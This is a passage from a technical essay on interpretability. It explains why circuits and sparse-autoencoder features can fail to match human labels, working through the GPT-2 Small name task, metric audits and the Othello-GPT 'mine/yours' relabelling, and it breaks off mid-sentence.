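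The researchers first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else is removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign a logic gate to each neuron. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

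As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once did reduce the number. Language models might have fewer interpretations for the same reason, since they use the same neurons for many tasks.

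Researchers have since found similar results in language models:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and attributes this to superposition.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.
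- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they were functionally interchangeable, so they may be several descriptions of one mechanism.
- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that a model can handle different examples of one task by different mechanisms, and that a single circuit can combine them.

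All four are about circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says it is still an open question whether circuits built from features have the same problem.

Interventions can narrow the options, but only if we limit how a model might encode its features. On a common view, an algorithm describes a model if changing the activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Testing this requires a map from activations to the steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm passes this test for any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.

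In their experiments, complicated maps passed the test perfectly on the indirect object task even in untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps passed less easily, and in the largest model they tested, these came close to perfect only after full training. SAE features are directions, so they are closer to the linear case. This is reassuring to the extent that models do encode features as directions.

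The premise about the aim still holds if we change "the structure that the model uses" to "a structure that the model uses". A mismatch with labels is then even easier to explain, because the labels and the dictionary could each fit a different correct description.

### Four causes of a low score

With that change, each of the four causes from network science has a counterpart for features.

The labels may be irrelevant. Suppose a model learns only from lists of chess moves, and someone labels each game with the weekday it was played. The weekday doesn't help predict the next move, so the model has no reason to represent it, and a correct dictionary would have no latent for it. A label that seems sensible can have the same problem. Makelov and colleagues therefore check their labels first. They replace GPT-2 Small's activations with reconstructions built from the labels alone, and the model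 still does the task well.

The labels and the features may capture different real structure. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues that traced how a language model adds 36 and 59. One feature was active for a last digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, and together they led to 95. In a simplified hypothetical version, all answers from 0 to 99 are equally common, one latent fires if the answer ends in 5, and another fires if it is in the nineties. Each latent fires on 10 answers, so for the label "the answer is 95", each has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of only 0.18. But 95 is the only answer on which both fire, so together they determine it exactly.

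A model may not contain the structure being looked for. The two smallest Pythia models that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the indirect object task. An SAE trained on one of them might lack a latent for the order of the names because the model doesn't compute that order. The model's failure at the task makes this likely but doesn't prove it, since a model could represent the order and still not use it well.

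Finally, the method may have failed. Makelov and colleagues found that when two attributes both mattered for the task, their SAEs tended to learn only the one that was stronger in the activations, even if the difference was slight. They reproduced the problem in toy models. In such cases, the labels correctly describe a distinction the model uses, but the SAE misses it.

Several causes can also apply at once. An SAE might miss a feature that one label describes well and also score poorly on another label that the model doesn't use.

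### Distinctions with no human counterpart

The two addition features are unexpected but easy to understand once someone points them out. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) describes a harder case, in which a missing concept makes the known ones seem contradictory. For example, people who think the Earth is flat might describe every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. They would expect one distance to rise as the other falls. But someone who travels downwards gets closer to both poles, which would make no sense to them until they added the concept of depth.

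Parisini and colleagues simulated this world and a flat one in which depth causes no such conflict. When they compared the directions for the known concepts with SAE directions by ordinary cosine similarity, they couldn't tell the two worlds apart. A measure that gave more weight to directions relevant to the prediction task separated them. So a standard comparison of directions can fail to show that the labels lack an important concept.

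Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Xeno-Interpretability*, arguing that language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. The label "violated expectation" is roughly right, but the model might be tracking something more precise that we have no concept for.

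They support the thesis with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all possible activations at one place in a model. A property that activations can have, such as representing Paris, picks out a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. The set of all possible properties is therefore the set of all subsets, written $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$. A description is a finite string of symbols. There are infinitely many of these, but we can arrange them in a numbered list, with the shortest first. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can contain all of its subsets:

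$$|\text{finite descriptions}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Some properties must therefore have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show which properties a trained model uses. The same argument applies to a thermostat. If temperature is continuous, most sets of temperatures have no finite description, yet a thermostat only distinguishes warm enough from too cold. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$ are arbitrary and represent nothing, and that only experiments can show whether models have xeno-representations. They also note that real networks store numbers with finite precision, which makes $\mathcal{Z}$ finite. One could then describe any property by listing all the activations that have it, although the list might be far too long to use.

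Another problem with the argument is that every distinction a trained model computes has a finite description. The model is a finite list of weights, and an SAE latent is a finite calculation on its activations, so "the activations for which latent 7 is above zero" is already such a description. Some properties have no finite description, but no such model could compute them. The thesis needs a distinction that we can describe in this way but can't understand, and comparing the sizes of infinite sets doesn't show whether such distinctions exist.

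Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers search. Training a probe requires labels, and researchers often judge even unsupervised methods by whether they can name the features these methods find. If researchers mostly look for familiar concepts, it isn't surprising that they mostly find them. The lack of known xeno-representations is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. It also isn't evidence that they exist. Pierucci and colleagues propose ways to look for them but don't report finding any.

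The addition features are enough to show that a model can use distinctions that a reasonable set of labels leaves out, so the case against relying on labels doesn't depend on this thesis.

### How features differ from communities

The theorems about networks concern the simplest kind of community detection, in which each node belongs to exactly one group. Features can overlap. A word can be French, a noun and part of a recipe at the same time, and a model can represent each of these more or less strongly. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to dictionaries of features.

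Unlike simple group membership, a latent's activation also varies in strength, whereas most labels are either present or absent. To calculate F1, an evaluator therefore has to decide how active a latent must be to count as firing, and a poor choice can give a good latent a low score.

However, human labels are more likely to be relevant to a language model than people's offices are to their friendships. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts. A low score on a common concept such as "French" is therefore stronger evidence against an SAE than a poor match with office labels is against a community detection method.

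How strongly a low score counts against an SAE depends on how often good SAEs get one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all SAEs are good and that bad ones score badly on a label 90% of the time. If good ones score badly 40% of the time because the label often doesn't fit the model, then about 69% of the SAEs with a low score are bad. If good ones score badly only 5% of the time, about 95% are. A low score is evidence of failure in both cases, but much stronger evidence if we have good reason to think the model uses the label. We have less reason to assume this for a protein model, which doesn't learn from human writing.

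The most useful difference is that researchers can experiment on a model. Nobody could rerun the karate club's history with one friendship removed, but a researcher can change an activation in a model, run it again and compare the outputs. Such experiments can test a dictionary without relying on how well its latents match human labels. For example, Makelov and colleagues replace activations with an SAE's reconstructions and check whether GPT-2 Small still ranks the right name above the wrong one. If it doesn't, the dictionary has lost something that the model needs for the task.

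Researchers can also read every weight in a model, whereas the process that formed a social network is hidden. But access to the weights doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues had that access for their XOR network and still found more than 45,000 explanations to choose from.

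## How a correct decomposition can get a low score

In the name task that Makelov and colleagues studied, we can calculate how much a correct dictionary's score would drop. In an appendix, they present several dictionaries that could all describe the same activations in GPT-2 Small, and they warn that common ways of comparing features might not show that these dictionaries are similar.

### Four dictionaries for the same activations

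In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", Mary is the answer and John is the repeated name. The order is 1 if the answer is mentioned first and 2 if it is mentioned second. The data set has 216 names.

Take the activation at the last word and subtract the average activation over all sentences. The separate dictionary, which Makelov and colleagues use for most of their tests, describes the remainder $x$ with one feature for the answer, one for the repeated name and one for the order:

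$$x = a_{\text{Mary}} + r_{\text{John}} + o_1$$

The fused dictionary has no feature for order. It has one feature for "the answer is Mary and comes first" and another for "the answer is Mary and comes second", and likewise for the repeated name:

$$x = a_{\text{Mary},1} + r_{\text{John},1}$$

The fused dictionary can reproduce the separate one exactly if each name feature takes half of the order feature:

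$$a_{\text{Mary},1} = a_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}o_1, \qquad r_{\text{John},1} = r_{\text{John}} + \tfrac{1}{2}o_1$$

$$a_{\text{Mary},1} + r_{\text{John},1} = a_{\text{Mary}} + r_{\text{John}} + o_1$$

This works for any two names and either order, so the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error. The fused one is more flexible, because its features for "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" could point in unrelated directions. Makelov and colleagues fitted both to GPT-2 Small and found that this flexibility made little difference. The reconstructions were nearly the same, and the fused features contained a shift for order much like the one in the equations.

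The gender dictionary describes a name with a strong feature for its usual gender and a weak correction for the particular name:

$$x = g_{\text{female}} + c_{\text{Mary}} + g'_{\text{male}} + c'_{\text{John}} + o_1$$

The pair dictionary has features for overlapping pairs of names. Suppose Mary, Anna and Jane form a group of three, with one feature for each pair in the group. Mary is then the sum of the two pairs she belongs to:

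$$p_{\text{Mary,Anna}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{Mary}} + a_{\text{Anna}} - a_{\text{Jane}})$$

$$p_{\text{Mary,Jane}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\text{Mary}} + a_{\text{Jane}} - a_{\text{Anna}})$$

$$p_{\text{Mary,Anna}} + p_{\text{Mary,Jane}} = a_{\text{Mary}}$$

The 216 names make 72 such groups, and the repeated names can have pairs of their own, so this dictionary also reproduces the separate one exactly. Makelov and colleagues use the same idea but link the names in a circle instead of in threes. Their experiments suggest that the SAEs they trained resembled this kind of dictionary more than any of the other three.

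The dictionaries differ in how many features one has to replace to edit a sentence:

| Dictionary | Latents in total | Active at once | Replaced to change the answer | Replaced to change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 434 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fused | 864 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gender | 438 | 5 | 2, or 1 if the gender stays the same | 1 |
| Pair | 434 | 5 | 2, or 1 within a group | 1 |

All four allow small, targeted edits. Makelov and colleagues contrast them with a dictionary of 92,880 features, one for every combination of answer, repeated name and order. Changing the answer in that dictionary also means replacing only one feature, but that feature describes the whole sentence. Judging an edit therefore requires considering how much of the activation it replaces as well as how many features it changes.

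### What each dictionary would score

Suppose every combination of two different names and an order is equally common, and each latent fires exactly when its feature is present. The separate dictionary has a perfect detector for the label "the answer is Mary", so its F1 for that label is 1.

In the fused dictionary, the latent for "Mary, first" fires only when the answer is Mary, which gives it a precision of 1. It misses the half of Mary's sentences in which she comes second, so its recall is 1/2:

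$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The latent for "Mary or Anna" fires on every sentence whose answer is Mary, but equally often when the answer is Anna. Its precision for Mary is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is also 2/3. Makelov and colleagues mostly require an F1 of at least 0.8 to count a latent as meaningful. Neither latent would pass when scored against labels for single names.

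The fused dictionary does far worse on the label "the order is 1". Its best latents, such as "Mary, first", fire on only one in 216 of the relevant sentences, which gives an F1 of about 0.009. Yet together, the 216 latents for answers that come first identify the order perfectly. A useless latent that fired on every sentence would score 2/3, because half the sentences have order 1. Makelov and colleagues point out this weakness of F1 for labels that apply to a large share of the data.

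The gender dictionary has an F1 of 1 for Mary, because the correction for her name fires exactly when she is the answer. It does badly if we compare directions instead. If the gender feature has length 3 and the correction has length 1 and is at right angles to it, the full direction for Mary has length $\sqrt{10}$, and its cosine similarity with the correction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.32$$

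The latent for "female" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same direction, even though it doesn't distinguish Mary from Anna. If several labels could share a latent, every female name would match this one and the score would be very high. The MCC pairs labels and latents one to one, so only one name can match it, and most of the others get 0.32.

Suppose the features in the pair dictionary have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The direction for Mary is the sum of two of them, so its cosine similarity with either is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. This is an idealisation, because the activations have only 64 dimensions and can't hold 216 directions at right angles. If we instead assume that the name directions are at right angles, the similarity falls to about 0.58.

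### How features can differ from labels

These examples, and two others from the same model, cover five kinds of divergence.

A feature can be finer than the label, as "Mary, first" is, or coarser. Makelov and colleagues found one component of GPT-2 Small in which a substantial number of latents tracked the gender of a name. If a component represented only gender, a correct dictionary would have no latent for Mary. The best match would be a "female" latent, which also fires for every other female name. If half of the 216 names are female, that latent's F1 for Mary is about 0.02.

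Features can overlap, as the pairs do, so that one latent covers parts of several labels and each label needs several latents. Features can also describe the same information as the labels but in different coordinates, as the gender dictionary does, and as size and elongation do when the labels are width and height.

Finally, the feature can be a different variable from the label. GPT-2 Small processes text from left to right, so at the first name it hasn't yet reached the repeated one. Its activation there can represent that this name is Mary but not whether Mary will be the answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore used different labels for activations at the names. With the label "the answer is Mary" at the first name, the latent for "this name is Mary" would have a precision and recall of 1/2, and no other combination of latents for first names could do better.

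The table shows how different metrics score each case. The label is always "the answer is Mary". The probe uses one latent, and half the sentences in its test set have the label. The cosine for "Mary, first" assumes that the name and order features have length 1 and are at right angles. The last two columns give the best F1 when several latents may be joined by OR (at least one must fire) or by AND (all must fire).

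| Divergence | Best latent | F1 | Probe accuracy | Cosine | F1 with OR | F1 with AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer | Mary, first | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Coarser | female | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overlapping | Mary or Anna | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Different coordinates | correction for Mary | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Different variable | this name is Mary | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

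No metric in the table is fair to all five. F1 and the probe give conflicting results for "Mary or Anna", for which the probe is 99.8% accurate. In a balanced test set, half the sentences are about Mary and the rest are spread over 215 other names, so Anna rarely appears.

It is also misleading to take the cosine of 1 for "female" as good agreement with the label. In a component that represents only gender, every female name has the same direction, so the comparison can't show that the names are indistinguishable.

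The ranking of the dictionaries depends on the labels as well as the metric. If the annotators had written down the first name in each sentence instead of the answer, the best latent in the separate dictionary would have an F1 of only 0.5 for "the first name is Mary", while the fused dictionary would have one that scores 0.67. With OR, the fused dictionary would reach 1, because Mary comes first either as an answer with order 1 or as a repeated name with order 2. The separate dictionary, which looked perfect with the answer labels, would then rank second. The two block models of the karate club would likewise have changed places if Zachary had recorded the club's officers.

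Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from labels for the first, second and third names, and it approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Even labels that look natural, as these do, are therefore worth checking against the model first, as Makelov and colleagues did.

### Giving credit for combinations

Klotz and colleagues respond to these problems by letting several latents represent a label together, combined with OR, so the label is predicted when any of them is active. Their method picks the latent that best matches the label, removes the examples it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1 score or when it reaches a limit, usually three latents. For Mary, it would pick "Mary, first" and then "Mary, second", which would raise the fused dictionary's score from 2/3 to 1. For order, three latents would cover only three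 of the 216 names, and the score would still be below 0.03.

Researchers tested SAEs for two image models on photographs labeled for birds' features and for everyday objects. Combining latents with OR consistently scored higher than using the single best latent. But OR can't raise the pair dictionary's score, because "Mary or Anna" already covers every sentence about Mary, and adding "Mary or Jane" only brings in sentences about Jane.

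That case requires AND, because Mary is the only name in both pairs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matches a label to the set of inputs on which all the chosen latents fire. Under this rule, the pair dictionary scores 1. The fused dictionary's score does not improve, because "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" never fire together.

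Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a bird's striped belly, which an SAE might split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Detecting a striped belly seems to require joining the two latents with AND, because OR would also count birds with stripes elsewhere and birds with plain bellies.

Zhang and colleagues also work out which labels a latent can match. In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If a model represents temperature along a line, one latent can pick out temperatures above 25 degrees. No single latent can pick out those between 15 and 25, but two latents joined by AND can, with one firing above 15 and the other below 25. No number of latents joined by AND can pick out temperatures "below 15 or above 25", because any region they form that includes both ends of the line must also include the middle.

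Their general condition uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Leaving aside points on the boundary, one latent can match a label exactly if the hull of the labelled points doesn't touch the hull of the other points. Several latents joined by AND can match it if the hull of the labelled points contains none of the others. These conditions show whether suitable latents could exist, not whether training would find them. Still, they mean that one latent can get a low score because of how the labelled points are arranged, even if the model represents the underlying quantity clearly.

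Researchers can also combine labels instead of latents. Makelov and colleagues tried to describe each latent with intersections such as "the answer is Mary and comes first" and with unions of up to 10 names. Under these rules, "Mary, first" and "Mary or Anna" both get an F1 of 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent which seems to mix several concepts may be one set of inputs for which people have no single word. "Mary or Anna" seems to mix two concepts only because we have names for individual people but no word for the pair.

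More freedom in matching latents to labels also produces more matches by chance. A dictionary of 1,000 latents contains 499,500 pairs, so for almost any label, some pair will fit fairly well. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs matched labels better as they got larger, so they subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Makelov and colleagues note that if any description is allowed, the best one for a latent is always "the inputs on which it fires", which explains nothing. A description has to be simple to be useful, and simplicity is harder to define than F1.

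### Scores that expect one latent per label

Some metrics specifically penalise a dictionary for spreading a label over several latents. The mutual information gap measures how much information each latent carries about a label, then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. In the fused dictionary, "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" are equally informative about Mary, so the gap is zero, although together they identify her perfectly. The two pair latents that include Mary also tie.

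Yang, Guo and colleagues report in *AlignSAE* (2025) that a standard SAE had a gap of 0.000 on all six relations, such as birthplace, in a set of questions about invented people. The gap would be zero if good latents tied, but also if the dictionary had lost the information, so we can't tell from the gap which happened. They then trained the SAE further with labels so that each relation got its own latent, which increased the gap. They acknowledge that this one-to-one match comes from the supervised training and needn't reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. Their SAE is useful for finding and changing these relations, but its larger gap isn't evidence that it describes the model more accurately than the standard SAE did.

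Mueller and colleagues use a set of scores that shows more clearly what went wrong. Completeness is high if a label can be predicted mostly from one latent, and low if the prediction depends on many. Disentanglement is high if a latent is useful for predicting only one label. Informativeness measures whether a classifier can recover the label from the latents at all. The fused dictionary would have low completeness for names but perfect informativeness. The pair dictionary would also score lower on disentanglement, because each latent helps to predict more than one name.

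The SAEs tested on labels such as tense and sentiment did well on disentanglement and informativeness but had low completeness. A probe generally needed about 10 latents before its accuracy stopped improving. A low score for the best single latent would therefore have understated how much the SAEs had captured. These results don't show whether the models themselves divide up tense and sentiment this way or the SAEs introduced the division.

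### An audit with known features

All the dictionaries for the name task are assumed to be correct. Chanin instead tested SAEs, which have to learn their features, on artificial activations whose correct decomposition he knew.

The activations come from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed to imitate several properties of language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can fire only if a general one, such as "dog", does. On average, about 34 features are active at once.

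Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for only a quarter of the features, and he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. He also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions of those 4,096 features.

Chanin made some of the labels by combining two or three features with AND and OR, because he argues that a concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the small letter. Even the perfect dictionary would get less than a full score on some of these labels if the probe could use only one latent. For example, if a label is "A or B", and A and B are equally common and rarely occur together, a latent for A detects about half the positive examples, so a probe that uses it gets about 75% right on a balanced test set.

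He then ranked the 35 SAEs by their k-sparse probing scores and by their MCC against the true features, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Label | Using 1 latent | Using 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
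| A combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature, as a control | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The ranking based on one latent was less reliable when labels combined several features. Using 16 latents made the ranking for these labels much better, as one would expect if the single-latent score was penalising SAEs for a poor fit between labels and features. The extra latents made the ranking for single features worse because the test became too easy. Nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

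These results are fairly encouraging for probing, which tended to favour the better SAEs even with one latent and labels that didn't match the features. But all 35 SAEs had the same features to learn, so the test doesn't show how probing would rank two correct dictionaries that divide the information differently, such as the separate and fused ones. Probing also correlated less strongly with Chanin's other measure of the truth, the F1 between latents and true features. That correlation was about 0.5 for the combined labels with either 1 or 16 latents.

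The trained SAEs were also far from perfect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent with its closest true feature, the best design had an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The true features were directions by construction, so the gap can't be due to unfamiliar concepts or to a model that stores information in some other form. The SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, which encourages them to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs face the same shortage in real language models.

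### Unfamiliar features and faulty metrics

Spurious correlation removal, which is meant to correct a biased classifier by zeroing the latents tied to an unwanted attribute, failed the audit in a different way. With the standard setting of 10 latents, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, the rank correlation between the score and the MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

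Unfamiliar labels can't explain the low score, because every feature in these tasks was among the 4,096 in the perfect dictionary, and each attribute consisted of at most two of them. Zeroing 10 latents may remove the one or two responsible for the attribute and also others that the classifier needs, though Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

The fused dictionary's score of 2/3 has a different cause, because it rises to 1 when the labels are combinations such as "the answer is Mary and comes first". A metric is bad if it gives a perfect dictionary a low score even when the labels match the dictionary's features. It is easy to check a metric for this flaw with artificial data, but not with a language model.

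Other tests in the audit don't need a perfect dictionary. Chanin saved four SAEs at many points during their training on Gemma-2-2B. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. He also ran the tests on one finished SAE five times, with a different random seed each time. With 10 latents, the standard deviation of the targeted probe perturbation score was 39% of its average, compared with 1.2% for probing with a single latent. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are the two SAEBench scores he considers too unreliable to use.

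A probing score depends on when latents fire, but not on their directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE could no longer rebuild activations properly, but its probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857.

F1 can also be misleadingly low because of the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a latent that is weakly active on every input and strongly active only on those with the label. A latent like this for Mary has an F1 of about 0.009 if the threshold is zero, but 1 if the threshold is between the weak and strong activations.

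## Trained models whose features did not follow the expected labels

The best-studied mismatch between labels and features in a trained model comes from the board game Othello. Researchers first labelled each square by the colour of its disc and concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. A year later, other researchers changed the labels and found a much simpler form.

### Black, white and empty

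In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a filled square never becomes empty again.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares where players had placed discs, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible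 first moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others had an extra layer that let them compute nonlinear functions. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
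|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained model than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

The linear probe's score is close to that of a probe that identified every empty square correctly but assigned colours to the discs at random. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so such a probe would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or about 23.5% of all squares.

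Li and colleagues also checked that the model used the information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The model therefore did represent the board, and Li and colleagues were wrong only about the form of the representation.

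### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
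| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The relative labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the model's task. Its training games contain random legal moves, so it only has to work out which moves are legal, and the rule is the same for both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of your discs between my new disc and one of my old ones. With the labels "black" and "white", the model would need one version of the rule for Black's turns and another for White's. Nanda and colleagues note that, in hindsight, the relative coding makes sense given the game's symmetry.

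The change of labels also explains why only the linear probe had failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black if $m$ and $t$ are equal and white if they differ. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as separate directions. A linear probe then has to find weights for which

$$w_1 m + w_2 t + w_0$$

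is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black give $w_1 + w_2 + w_0 > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + w_0 > 0$. Adding them gives $w_0 > 0$. The two cases in which it is white give $w_0 < 0$ in the same way, so no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$ and get the colour right every time.

Scoring an SAE against the original labels would have been just as unfair. Suppose the SAE has a perfect latent for "my disc is on D3", and all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common there. Half of the latent's activations would be on black discs, and it would activate on half of the black discs, so its F1 for "D3 is black" would be 0.5.

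Besides the better probe score, Nanda and colleagues had evidence from editing the model's activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the more complicated edits through the nonlinear probe. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found parts of the model that gathered information only from the player's own moves, and others only from the opponent's moves.

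Another feature missing from the original list of labels was whether the latest move had flipped a disc. A linear probe for this feature reached an F1 of 0.97. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model seems to use this information too.

They describe the first choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their own account was also incomplete, because from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest it may also use shortcuts that don't need the full board.

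### Later studies of Othello models

The advantage of the relative labels has held up. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the original model and found that linear probes were 74.5% accurate for black and white and 98.6% accurate for mine and theirs. The linear probe for the relative labels also achieved 92% of the possible improvement over a baseline that predicts the board without working out which discs flip. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work in models trained on variants of the rules.

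Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid probes in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, in some tests without using information about which positions corresponded. The aligned features were very similar, which they take as stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. The similarity shows that the models share structure, but not whether "black and white" or "mine and yours" describes that structure better, because two models could share either coding.

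In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe individual neurons with short rules about which squares are empty, mine or theirs, the latest move, and the discs it flipped. A typical rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes one way for a move on C0 to be legal. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, such rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

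Researchers tested the rules by switching off the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. On squares away from the centre, the model's probability for the move then fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns, although the model usually had other ways to find the move. Labels for single squares may also be too broad, since one neuron can respond to a pattern of three squares.

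*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) challenges the idea that such models use the board as a whole. The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained several kinds of model, including a transformer, on a few examples. A model that relied on the board for new tasks should give the same answer to two games that lead to the same board, and should be able to give different answers for different boards. The test only uses whether two boards are the same, so it doesn't depend on whether the model stores colours or owners.

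The models did poorly, even though about 90% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. They tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers instead trained models to output the board, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still implied the right legal moves. For these models, the set of legal moves may be a better label than the full position.

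This result is compatible with accurate probes. If a probe is right about each of 64 squares 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 53% of the time. The new test also measures how a model learns another task, and a model could have information about a square without using it for that task. But the result gives us a reason to doubt that a complete list of square labels describes what the model relies on.

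How well features fit the expected labels also depends on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding that a model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. A model trained on random games didn't have this problem. In that model, Cao and colleagues found directions for types of illegal move, such as playing out of turn. These types describe changes between boards, so labels that list only the contents of each square would leave them out. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the directions affect the model's predictions.

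Even the successful labels may be only one way of dividing up the information. Mine, yours and empty on 64 squares give 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each kind of content. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix $B$, and the score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

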